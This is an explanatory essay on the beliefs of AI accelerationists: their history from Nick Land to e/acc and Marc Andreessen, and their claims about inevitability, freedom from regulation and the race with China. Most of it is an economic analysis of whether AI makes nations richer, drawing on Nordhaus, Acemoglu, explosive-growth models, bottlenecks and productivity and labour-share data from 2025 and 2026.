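# The beliefs of AI accelerationists: prosperity, inevitability, freedom from constraint and the race between nations

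## What AI accelerationists believe and where the view came from

AI accelerationism is the view that people should develop artificial intelligence as fast as possible and that slowing it does more harm than good. Most of its prominent advocates are American investors, engineers and company heads. The name comes from an older school of philosophy and took its present sense in 2022 from effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began on Twitter. Several of the executives and officials who argue for speed use neither label.

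A few terms recur in the dispute. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Making one requires a great deal of compute, which is the chips and processing time used to train and run AI. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone can run it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as humans, and superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all of it.

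### The four claims as one argument

The case for speed comes down to four claims:

1. AI makes nations richer (the prosperity claim).
2. AI will surpass humans, and nobody can prevent it (the inevitability claim).
3. The nation that leads in AI will dominate the world economy (the race claim).
4. Therefore nobody should constrain the development of AI (the freedom claim).

Accelerationists rarely present these beliefs as a single argument. Some would deny that the case for freedom from constraint depends on the other beliefs, because they oppose regulation on principle, even for unimportant technologies. But as an argument about AI in particular, the freedom claim is a conclusion that needs support from the other claims.

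Prosperity by itself is a reason to want AI but only a weak reason to hurry. Suppose AI will double a country's income, and two years of extra testing would make a disaster less likely. If the country waits, it loses two years of gains but keeps everything after that. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the investor Marc Andreessen (2023) strengthens the case for speed by including the deaths that faster AI might have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder". The claim that nations are in a race strengthens it much further, because if a rival uses the two years to pull ahead and its lead lasts, the cautious country loses far more than two years of growth.

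Accelerationists use the inevitability claim, by contrast, to rule out stopping. Their case needs a weak version of it, in which somebody will build the technology but who builds it and when remain open. If AI were going to arrive on the same date whatever anyone did, there would be no point in urging people to hurry, and regulation would be harmless because it would have no effect. The weak version and the race claim support each other, because each country keeps building in the expectation that the other will. A treaty that both sides could verify would therefore weaken both claims, but not the prosperity claim.

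The claims about prosperity, inevitability and the race between nations do not by themselves show that AI developers should be free from constraint. A government could accept all three and still require developers to test their models and guard them against theft. And if developers could lose control of AI, a country would not clearly benefit from building it first. The argument also needs the premise that AI is safe enough to build at full speed, or that more AI is the best defence against any dangers it brings. Accelerationists seldom present this as a premise, but much of their disagreement with the people whose views are closest to theirs is about it.

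### From Warwick to Silicon Valley

In 1972 the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether the revolutionary path might be to go further into the market and "accelerate the process". Nick Land, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, developed the idea in the 1990s with the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a collective of staff and students. Land saw capitalism as an autonomous force that remakes society, and expected it to end in machines that surpass and eliminate humanity. He therefore accepted the inevitability claim but not the prosperity claim, at least as it applies to humans. The group had broken up by the early 2000s. The critic Benjamin Noys popularised the word "accelerationism" in 2010, in a book hostile to the idea. Land willingly kept the word, and wrote in his 2017 essay *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* that anyone still making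 up their mind about it had "better do so quickly".

AI accelerationists do not share the aims of two other movements that go by the same name. In the 2010s Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams proposed a left-wing accelerationism that would take over the technology of capitalism, especially automation, to get beyond capitalism. Far-right militants use the word for racial violence meant to bring down society and make way for a white ethnostate.

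Effective accelerationism began in May 2022, when a pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced it in a post that he later admitted was partly a joke. Two months later, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the movement's doctrine in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argue from thermodynamics that the universe favours life and intelligence because these are good at capturing and using up energy. They also describe capitalism as a form of intelligence, an idea they credit to Land. Their case against regulation borrows a theorem from the biologist Ronald Fisher, which states that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members vary more in fitness. Regulators, they argue, reduce variety and so slow a civilisation's adaptation. But fitness in Fisher's theorem means success at reproducing, and an economy could become very fit in that sense without becoming good for the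 people in it. The two founders partly accept this. They profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence, and they count Jezos among the movement's post-humanists, who expect minds to move out of biological bodies.

The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces e/acc's appeal among investors to what the movement opposed. The name e/acc mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many effective altruists fear that AI could end in human extinction. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training anything more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. More than a thousand people, including AI researchers, signed at the start. Technologists who had grown up defending their right to build and share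 software were disheartened to see colleagues ask for restraint before the harm was visible. Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, were among those who took up e/acc.

The movement was milder in some respects than its slogans. Bayeslord wrote that work on aligning AI with human welfare was valuable "reliability engineering", and e/acc followers split about evenly between left and right in an informal Twitter poll. Tan called himself a moderate Democrat and e/acc nonpartisan. This amused Xenogothic, a writer from the older accelerationist circle, who said in *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) that he had long thought of e/acc as "a centrist accelerationism". Land has expressed support for e/acc. In December 2023 *Forbes* identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

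### Andreessen's two essays and the move to Washington

Andreessen, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) with Ben Horowitz, made these ideas accessible to politicians. He published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023 because, he told the *Stratechery* podcast, a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

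Andreessen rejects four of the five fears the essay considers, which are that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs or make inequality ruinous. He accepts the fifth, that AI will help bad people do bad things, but answers that nearly all such acts are already crimes and that defenders can use AI too. He then adds a danger that he ranks above the rest, which is that China wins "global AI dominance". The essay therefore contains the prosperity, race and freedom claims, along with the missing premise about safety. He writes that AI is a program that people own and control, and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. This argument is too quick, because a program need not be alive to pursue an objective that its developers trained into it.

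He wavers on whether AI's advance is inevitable. He writes that only a world government watching every computer could stop it now, but also that AI will advance quickly "if we let it". This amounts to saying that AI could be stopped, but only by means no free society should accept.

He also questions his opponents' motives. He says the campaign for Prohibition in the United States joined sincere "Baptists" with "Bootleggers" who stood to profit, and he counts salaried AI safety researchers among the Bootleggers. By that test he is one too, since his firm invests in AI companies and he ends the essay by promising its support to the engineers who build AI. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* describes both effective altruism and e/acc as a "thin philosophical veneer" on the industry's usual impulses. A financial interest is a good reason to check someone's evidence, but it doesn't settle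 whether their argument is right.

Andreessen's manifesto followed in October 2023. It is mostly about technology and markets in general, with only a few paragraphs on AI. Andreessen defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine", and lists Land, Beff Jezos and bayeslord among his "patron saints". But he rejects Land's view that the machine has no lasting need of people, insisting that it works for humans and that they will always be the masters of technology. The enemies he lists include the precautionary principle, "tech ethics" and the phrase "existential risk". Near the end he quotes the physicist David Deutsch on a future that is "open, not predetermined", which makes it hard to cite him in support of the inevitability claim.

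Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) placed the manifesto in a debate among three camps. One wanted AI paused or tightly restricted, and another opposed limits on innovation. A third, which included many academics, dismissed both as hype and wanted attention paid to present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost livelihoods. The accelerationists and those who want a pause share the belief that AI will decide the fate of civilisation.

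The view reached government in 2025, as *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) recounts. Donald Trump's administration replaced Joe Biden's safety-focused executive order with one on "removing barriers to American leadership in AI", and it backed a $500 billion investment programme led by OpenAI. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to discuss opportunity, not safety. Trump had also brought in the investor David Sacks to advise on AI and cryptocurrency. The essays were probably not the only cause. Investors were putting large sums into AI in the same months, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a strong model, which would have alarmed Washington even without Andreessen's writing.

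Andreessen's firm has held to this view since. On January 1, 2026 it reposted a 2023 conversation about the manifesto, Horowitz and Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, and in May it argued against predictions of mass unemployment. Fortune (2026) paired that argument with a reply from the economist Anton Korinek, who expects that if the quest for AGI succeeds, "labor itself becomes optional for the economy". Korinek's point exposes a tension in the accelerationist case, because accelerationists claim that AI will inevitably surpass people, while the historical record of machines creating jobs comes from machines that did not.

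### Who accepts which claims

Andreessen and Horowitz come closest to holding all four beliefs, though with a reservation about inevitability. Verdon holds the beliefs in inevitability and freedom from constraint more fully, but *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) doesn't describe a race between America and China. It mentions the Chinese Communist Party only as an example of how even total surveillance would fail to steer a complex society. The claim about a race entered the accelerationist case later, mostly from people concerned with politics in Washington.

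Sacks, at the other end, argues for American leadership and light regulation and doesn't appeal to the will of the universe. He signed the administration's AI plan of July 2025, whose title begins "Winning the Race". Jensen Huang, a co-founder of the chip maker Nvidia, also talks about growth and American leadership. Unusually, he has argued that winning the race calls for looser limits on chip sales to China, because America leads when the whole world builds on American hardware. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded the company Mechanize in 2025 to automate all work, hold the strongest form of the inevitability claim, arguing that human choices barely alter the course of technology.

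Others accept the accelerationists' claims about prosperity and the race between nations but reject the premise that AI is safe to build at full speed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects enormous benefits from AI and wants democracies to stay ahead of China, but he considers the technology dangerous and calls for rules. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence was probably years away, not decades, and that the United States had to reach it before China. He also thought that nobody yet knew how to control such a system, and he expected the government to take charge of the work. Because both men see AI as dangerous, they respond to the race by favoring security and oversight rather than the deregulation Andreessen wants.

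Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk are harder to classify because what they say or do has changed. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that his company wanted to work with government to prevent harm. In July 2024 he wrote in *The Washington Post* about whether democracies or authoritarian states would control AI, and that September he promised "shared prosperity" on a scale people could not yet imagine. Musk signed the pause letter of March 2023 and within months had founded xAI to build frontier models. He still calls AI dangerous, so his conduct has changed more than his stated opinion.

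### What the executives' own writing can show

Pérez-Urbina tried to measure such positions systematically. He listed 19 people with direct power over the funding and development of AI as of March 2025: 11 chief executives, three chief technology officers and five managing partners of venture capital firms. He then searched for book chapters, opinion pieces and blog posts of at least 750 words that they had published since 2017. From a pool of 32, he kept two each by the seven people who had written most, and most often, on the subject: Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Vinod Khosla, Sundar Pichai, Mustafa Suleyman and Hemant Taneja.

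What he looked for was "techno-supremacy", an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. He tagged individual sentences with codes, some for expressions of that trust (a utopian future, technology as the engine of progress) and some for the way an author handles worries about AI. Each code carries a weight of 1 or 2, and he counted codes per thousand words. If P is the weighted total on the side of the doctrine and A the total against it, then

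adherence = P − A, and balance = min(P, A) / (P + A).

His example is a 2,000-word text in which six sentences present technology as the driver of progress (weight 2) and four put efficiency first (weight 1). Per 1,000 words, that gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. Adding 2 for dismissive or technology-first responses to worries brings P to 10. If A is 5, adherence is 5 and balance is one third, on a scale where 0 means wholly one-sided and 0.5 means even.

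On average, the texts leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but the spread was very wide. Andreessen's two essays were the most one-sided in its favour, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy were far on the opposite side. Ten of the 14 texts combined a utopian future with technology as the main or inevitable driver of progress. In 13 texts, the author acknowledged some risk, then argued that it was justified, manageable or solvable with more technology. In the other, his manifesto, Andreessen acknowledged no risk. Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one.

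The spread is the most believable of these results, because it is large and agrees with what the authors plainly say. The evidence for the trend is much weaker, because it rests on two texts per person, written for different occasions. Amodei prepared his 2023 remarks for a summit on AI safety, and Pichai wrote his 2025 text for the Paris summit, whose hosts had put action and innovation on the agenda. Pérez-Urbina grants that such differences may come from the audience rather than a change in belief.

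A more serious problem with Pérez-Urbina's coding is that a counter-argument to a worry about AI raises an author's score whether or not it is correct, and so does mentioning that other people have a worry. An author who gives a sound reply to a bad objection therefore scores as more devoted to technology. The scores also can't be used to count believers in inevitability, because a single code covers technology as the "essential, primary, or inevitable" engine of progress. Pérez-Urbina calls his scores heuristics, warns against reading them as measures of belief, and describes his paper as discourse against the doctrine. The sample excludes Musk because he had published nothing long enough to qualify, and Verdon and Sacks were never on the initial list.

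### The TESCREAL reading

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace these beliefs to a broader set of ideologies. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these ideologies overlap, share founders and have roots in twentieth-century eugenics. They see accelerationists and "doomers", who expect AI to destroy humanity, as two branches of one movement. In their view, both use a distant utopia or apocalypse to justify building AGI, and both draw attention away from people whom AI systems harm now.

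Critics reply that the bundle is not coherent. Ozy Brennan objected in the magazine *Asterisk* that Gebru and Torres treat different philosophies as a single one and take thought experiments out of context. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes called the idea a left-wing conspiracy theory and pointed out that some of the doctrines contradict each other. The philosopher Seth Lazar found it highly polemical, and Torres answered that whether something is polemical depends on who is judging it.

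The reading has some merit as an account of where e/acc's ideas came from. The founders of e/acc took half its name from effective altruism, if only to mock it, and their hope that minds will spread to the stars is older than they are. The reading is much less useful for explaining disagreements over how fast to develop AI. Some people in the bundle signed the pause letter and others jeered at it, so membership cannot explain which side a person took. Jezos and bayeslord would also not have accepted the grouping. In their tenets, they explicitly contrast e/acc with transhumanism and treat the effective altruists who oppose AGI as adversaries.

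## The claim that AI makes nations richer

The prosperity claim begins with economic growth in general. Andreessen writes in his manifesto that "everything good is downstream of growth". He names three sources of growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Rich countries have few children and natural resources are limited, so he thinks only technology can keep growth going. He considers AI more important than other technologies because it is a "universal problem solver". Hagy (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ says the myth of Frankenstein*, reported Andreessen's estimate that AGI could lift American growth from about 2% a year to 100%. At that rate the economy would be about a thousand times larger after ten years.

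Andreessen also argues that nearly everyone would share in the gains. He cites a finding by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the value it produces, and concludes that innovation is "inherently philanthropic". Few economists doubt that AI will raise output. Whether it makes most people in a country much richer depends on how much output rises and who receives the gains.

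### What Nordhaus measured

The 2% figure comes from *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004). Suppose every firm in an industry can make a product for $10, and one firm finds a way to make it for $8. Nordhaus estimated that an innovator keeps about 7% of the saving in the first year, so this firm would charge $8.14 and buyers would get $1.86 of the $2. The innovator's share shrinks further as rivals copy the method and patents run out.

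Nordhaus did not trace individual inventions. He compared profit margins with productivity growth in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. If innovators had kept much of what they created, margins would have widened a lot when productivity rose quickly, and they widened only a little. The data could not also tell him how fast an innovator's advantage fades, so he assumed 20% a year, which fits the records of how long firms keep renewing their patents. A simplified form of his calculation is

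share kept = α × (r − g) / (r − g + λ),

where λ is the yearly rate at which the advantage fades, r is the rate at which investors discount future profits, and g is the growth rate of the economy. With his central values (α = 0.07, λ = 0.20, r = 0.10, g = 0.03) the share is 1.8%. His own figure is 2.2%, within a range of 1.3% to 3.3%.

This supports Andreessen's broad point that buyers have gained far more from past inventions than inventors have. But Nordhaus counted only profits above the normal return on an equally risky investment. If an AI company spends $100 billion on data centres and earns the normal return on them, none of that income counts towards the 2%. The owners of a technology can therefore earn much more from it than this 2%.

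The share that AI companies keep may also differ from the half-century average. Nordhaus observed that drug makers seem to keep a substantial part of the value of their products, while farmers and the makers of farm equipment have kept little. He expected firms to struggle to profit from information because it is cheap to copy, as open-weight models are. Frontier models may be harder to copy, since few companies can afford the compute to train one. If an AI company kept half of the savings at first and lost its advantage at only 5% a year, the formula above would give it a 29% share.

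Nordhaus used his result to argue that investors had overvalued "new economy" companies, whose value rose by roughly $5.8 trillion between 1995 and 2000. He calculated that the rise was justified only if these companies could keep at least half of the gains from their technology. If they kept 7%, the rise should have been about $410 billion. An investor who cites the 2% figure for AI has the same reason to doubt the share prices of AI companies.

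More importantly, the figure Andreessen uses divides the gains between innovators and buyers and leaves out workers. Suppose an insurer replaces a thousand clerks with AI and passes the whole saving to its customers. The innovator keeps almost none of the gain, as Andreessen says, but the clerks still lose their jobs.

### A small estimate: 0.66% in ten years

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated AI's effect on total factor productivity, the part of output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain. In his framework, the effect depends on the share of economic activity that AI affects and the average cost saving in that activity, as Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) sets out. For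 example, if lorry transport were 5% of the economy and became 20% cheaper, the country could produce the same output with 1% fewer resources.

Acemoglu built the share from two studies, which *Contra Acemoglu on AI* recounts. One found that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, and the other suggested that automation would pay for itself in about 23% of those. Multiplying them gives 4.6%. For the saving, he averaged two experiments in which AI tools cut labour costs by 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of the tasks, so the total saving is 14.4%. Then

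0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066,

or 0.66% over ten years, which is less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are outdated. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images), not language models. The experiments on cost savings used early language models that helped a person write a document or answer a customer. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) point out that the low forecasts consider only models such as GPT-4, while the difficulty of the tasks models can complete has doubled about every seven months.

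Nobody has measured the two inputs for the models of late 2026, so the lower rows of this table use illustrative assumptions.

| Assumption | Share of economy affected | Average cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07 |
| Automation pays in all of the exposed 20% of tasks | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.3 |
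| AI can help with half of all tasks, pays in half of those, and saves about twice as much | 25% | 30% | 7.5% | 0.7 |
| AI pays in half of all tasks and halves their cost | 50% | 50% | 25% | 2.3 |

The third row matches a published result. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year, ten times his figure. The gain in the last row would roughly double the long-run growth of American productivity. So Acemoglu's method can produce large estimates, and his pessimism comes mostly from the numbers he put into it. The assumptions in the last row are plausible as a description of what AI can do in an office, but much less plausible as a forecast of what firms across the whole economy will have adopted within ten years.

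*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects instead that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but excludes the most important ways AI could affect it, such as faster scientific discovery. The formula also works best for small changes. It treats the economy as fixed except that some tasks become cheaper, so it cannot describe a world in which AI does most of the work.

### A large estimate: growth above 30% a year

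Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-founded Mechanize, asked what would happen if AI could do every job. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, start from a standard equation for output:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3,

where L is the number of workers, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and A is the level of technology. At present, investment can add machines but cannot add workers. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 23% (2^0.3 = 1.23), and each further doubling needs more investment than the last. But if AI can replace any worker, L includes AI systems, and investment can increase both L and K. Doubling both doubles output. Output then grows in proportion to capital, once capital includes the AI systems, and a country that reinvests a fixed share of its income keeps growing at a fixed rate even if A never improves.

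How fast it grows depends on the share of income it saves, s, and on the cost of an AI that does one person's work, c. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated c, the cost of an AI worker, from the price of computing. They assumed that the human brain performs about 3 × 10^22 operations a year and that a dollar buys about 2 × 10^18, which gives $15,000 per AI worker. At that cost, the country would have to save 20% of its income, which many Western countries have done.

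The result depends heavily on the guess about how much computing it takes to match a brain. Growth in this model is proportional to s / c^0.7, so if it takes ten times as much, c is $150,000 and growth falls from 30% to about 6%. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that explosive growth would then look unlikely at 2023 prices, though they expected the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years. Equipment also wears out, and if it lost 30% of its value each year, the country would have to save 40% of its income. The $15,000 also excludes the cost of robots, which AI would need to fit a pipe or lift a patient.

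In the model, if AI also does research, productivity (A) also rises and growth speeds up year after year. Good ideas get harder to find over time, which slows this down. But under the usual estimate of how much harder they get, growth still accelerates as long as doubling capital raises output by more than about 60%.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even". Andreessen's figure of 100% growth a year is more than three times their threshold for explosive growth.

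Acemoglu's estimate and this one do not contradict each other, because his is for AI that does about 5% of the economy's work and this one is for AI that does all of it. O'Neill and colleagues attribute most of the spread in published forecasts to the same difference in assumptions, since AI researchers expect AGI and most economists do not. The strongest version of the prosperity claim therefore depends on AI surpassing humans. If it does not, the outcome depends on the tasks AI cannot do.

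### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is a task that AI does badly and that the rest of production cannot do without. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, call such tasks weak links. In their model, total output Y depends on the output of each task, Y₁, Y₂ and so on:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

The number σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. If every task but one had infinite output, total output would equal the output of the remaining task.

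When σ = ½, the formula becomes 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … It then describes a job done in steps, where 1/Yᵢ is the time step i takes. Making one step instant saves only the time it used to take. If the step took 2% of the total time, output rises by 2%. If it took half, output doubles, and if it took 90%, output rises tenfold. Most of the gain therefore comes late, when little of the job is left for people to do.

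Workers can also move to the tasks that AI doesn't do. In a similar calculation, Erdil and Besiroglu assume that AI does 90% of tasks at almost no cost and that everyone who used to do them switches to the other 10%. The switch adds another factor of ten, so output rises a hundredfold. Bottlenecks of this kind delay the gains and prevent infinite growth, but they still allow enormous growth.

The history of computing shows how long the delay can be. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's remark that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet the American economy kept growing at about 2% a year. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) explains that computers can invert matrices quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. The comparison with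 AI is imperfect, because choosing what to calculate is the sort of task that newer AI systems attempt.

Jones and Tonetti's study of past growth supports the accelerationists more than their forecasts do. They find that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the same kinds of task. If American businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Andreessen is right, then, that this kind of technology has been the main source of growth. But when Jones and Tonetti extend past patterns into the future, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In their extreme case, where the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

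These dates are uncertain. The economists warn that the draft's numbers may change, and they identified which tasks firms had automated by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor objects to the fastest scenario's 13% growth in 2040, expecting earlier automation to push growth to at least 30%. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) finds that the two camps differ mainly in how seriously they take bottlenecks.

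Theory cannot settle whether bottlenecks will prevent runaway growth, because the answer depends on the speed of automation. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which growth can run away despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that the need for people to check AI's work might outlast other bottlenecks. Even if AI did 99% of the work, the remaining 1%, human oversight, would prevent runaway growth. By the arithmetic above, though, an economy with 1% of its work left to people could still produce a hundred times as much as before, which would satisfy most accelerationists.

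Jones adds, as a point against haste, that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers sooner, because an attacker has to break only one link. A system that is superhuman at programming and mediocre at everything else would do little for growth, yet it could help someone break into a bank's computers.

### What the figures for 2025 and 2026 show

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on December 8, shows that American output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, and was 2.4% higher than a year earlier. *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) reported that GDP grew at a rate of 4.3% in the same quarter while employers added only 63,000 jobs a month.

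The quarterly figure is volatile, though an accelerationist could read it as a sign that AI is doing more of the work. A month earlier the bureau had put it at 3.6%, and the 1.3-point revision is larger than the whole yearly effect that Aghion and Bunel expect from AI. Longer averages are steadier. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2% since 1947. The improvement over the 2010s only brings the United States back to about its post-war average, and the period began three years before ChatGPT came out. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*).

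Building AI and using it raise GDP in different ways. When a company builds a data centre, the spending counts as investment straight away, whether or not anyone later finds the models useful. Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Barack Obama, calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025, although that investment made up only about 4% of GDP. The 92% figure overstates the boost, because American companies import much of the equipment and imports add nothing to GDP. Even so, a country can grow quickly for a few years by building AI and then slow down when the building stops. AI makes it richer in the long run only if the people who use AI produce more.

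Output per hour can rise because workers have more equipment or because they use it better, and the official figures do not separate the two. They also do not measure how much of the rise, if any, came from AI. Total factor productivity would be a better guide, because it subtracts the contribution of capital. Growth was also uneven across industries. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour fell by 0.1% in manufacturing and rose by 5.0% in nonfinancial corporations.

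Studies of individual workers show gains from using AI, though the gains are smaller across a whole job than in a single task. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve 15% more problems an hour, with the largest gains among beginners. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations well suited to chatbots and found that they saved about 3% of their time on average. The two results are consistent if AI speeds up only some parts of a job. The workers in both studies used weaker models than those of late 2026, so the studies are better evidence of how gains spread than of how large they can become.

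The figures show that growth of anything like 30% a year has not begun, but they rule out little else. An effect as small as the one Acemoglu estimates would not be detectable in them, and one of 0.7 points could easily be missed.

### Whether organisations set the pace

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, offers an explanation for slow economic gains from AI. An AI method can improve in months, but people then have to turn it into products, and firms have to retrain staff, redesign their work and decide who is responsible for mistakes. The paper compares AI with electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where errors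 do the most harm, as in hospitals.

They and Rishi Bommasani applied the argument to much stronger AI in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). The three call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on its capabilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Many jobs consist mostly of open-ended tasks, such as managing a team or judging whether a business plan makes sense.

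Believers in rapid growth answer that firms will soon no longer have to adapt to AI. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that a company could bring in much like a new employee, without rebuilding anything. Companies could copy it as soon as the first one worked. If old firms still adapted too slowly, new firms built around AI could undercut them.

Andreessen answers that governments hold back the slow industries. He told James Pethokoukis, in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, that the sectors "in which innovation has been allowed to happen have leapt ahead", while health care, education and housing have stagnated. The prosperity claim therefore depends partly on the claim about freedom from constraint, because on his account deregulation would remove the bottlenecks.

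The drop-in worker is a good reply for jobs that people already do entirely through a computer, but a weaker one for the rest of the economy. Even if an AI drafts a perfect building plan, construction still has to wait for the site, the materials and the builders. Andreessen is surely right about some rules, such as limits on building homes, but deregulation would not let a nurse wash ten patients at once. The clearest test is whether new firms with few staff and many AI agents start taking large parts of established markets. If they do, Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity will look wrong.

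If organisations set the pace of AI adoption, firms will take years to absorb the models they already have, and delaying the next frontier model by several months would reduce growth only slightly. If AI systems that can work as drop-in workers arrive soon, each month of delay could mean much more lost growth. An accelerationist who argues for speed on grounds of prosperity alone therefore has to assume that drop-in workers will arrive soon.

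### Who receives the gains

National income can rise while most people's income falls. Suppose a country's output is 100 and workers receive 53% of it. If AI raises output to 120 but cuts workers' share to 40%, their total pay falls by 9%, from 53 to 48. Owners of companies, land and computing equipment receive all of the increase in output and some of what workers used to earn.

The United States had moved some way towards that position by 2026 but had not reached it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose by 0.7% in the year to the third quarter, while output per hour rose by 2.4%. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 18.7%. The labour share, the part of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits, fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Workers still became slightly better off on average, but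 that average includes executives and so may not describe a typical employee.

AI cannot explain most of the long decline in the share of US income that goes to workers. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) puts that share at 63.9% in early 2000, and *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows it mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. More than half of the fall since 2000 therefore happened before anyone used a large language model. The record still undermines Andreessen's argument that markets set wages according to workers' productivity, so technology "drives wages up, not down". American productivity has risen faster than pay for a quarter of a century.

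His argument also confuses output per worker, which is an average, with the output an employer would lose if one worker left. Wages depend on the latter, and AI can reduce it while raising the average. In the model of full automation, if an AI that costs about $15,000 can do everything a worker does, employers have no reason to pay a person much more than that. Andreessen replies with comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying some things from others. This explains why people might still find work alongside superior machines, but it doesn't guarantee that the work would pay enough to live on.

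Bottlenecks limit growth but also protect wages. As long as production needs people for an essential task, faster machines make that task relatively scarce, and people who can do it may earn more. If AI can do every task, growth can become explosive, but wages lose this protection. The models suggest that wages are least secure under the conditions that allow the fastest growth, although accelerationists often promise explosive growth and high wages together.

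Evidence on employment is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records and found a relative fall in employment of about 13% since late 2022 among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. Employment among older workers in the same jobs held steady. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale examined the whole labour market and found no clear disruption since the release of ChatGPT. In the Danish records, Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out effects on earnings or hours larger than 1%. These findings are compatible, since employers may stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss anyone, and young workers in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce.

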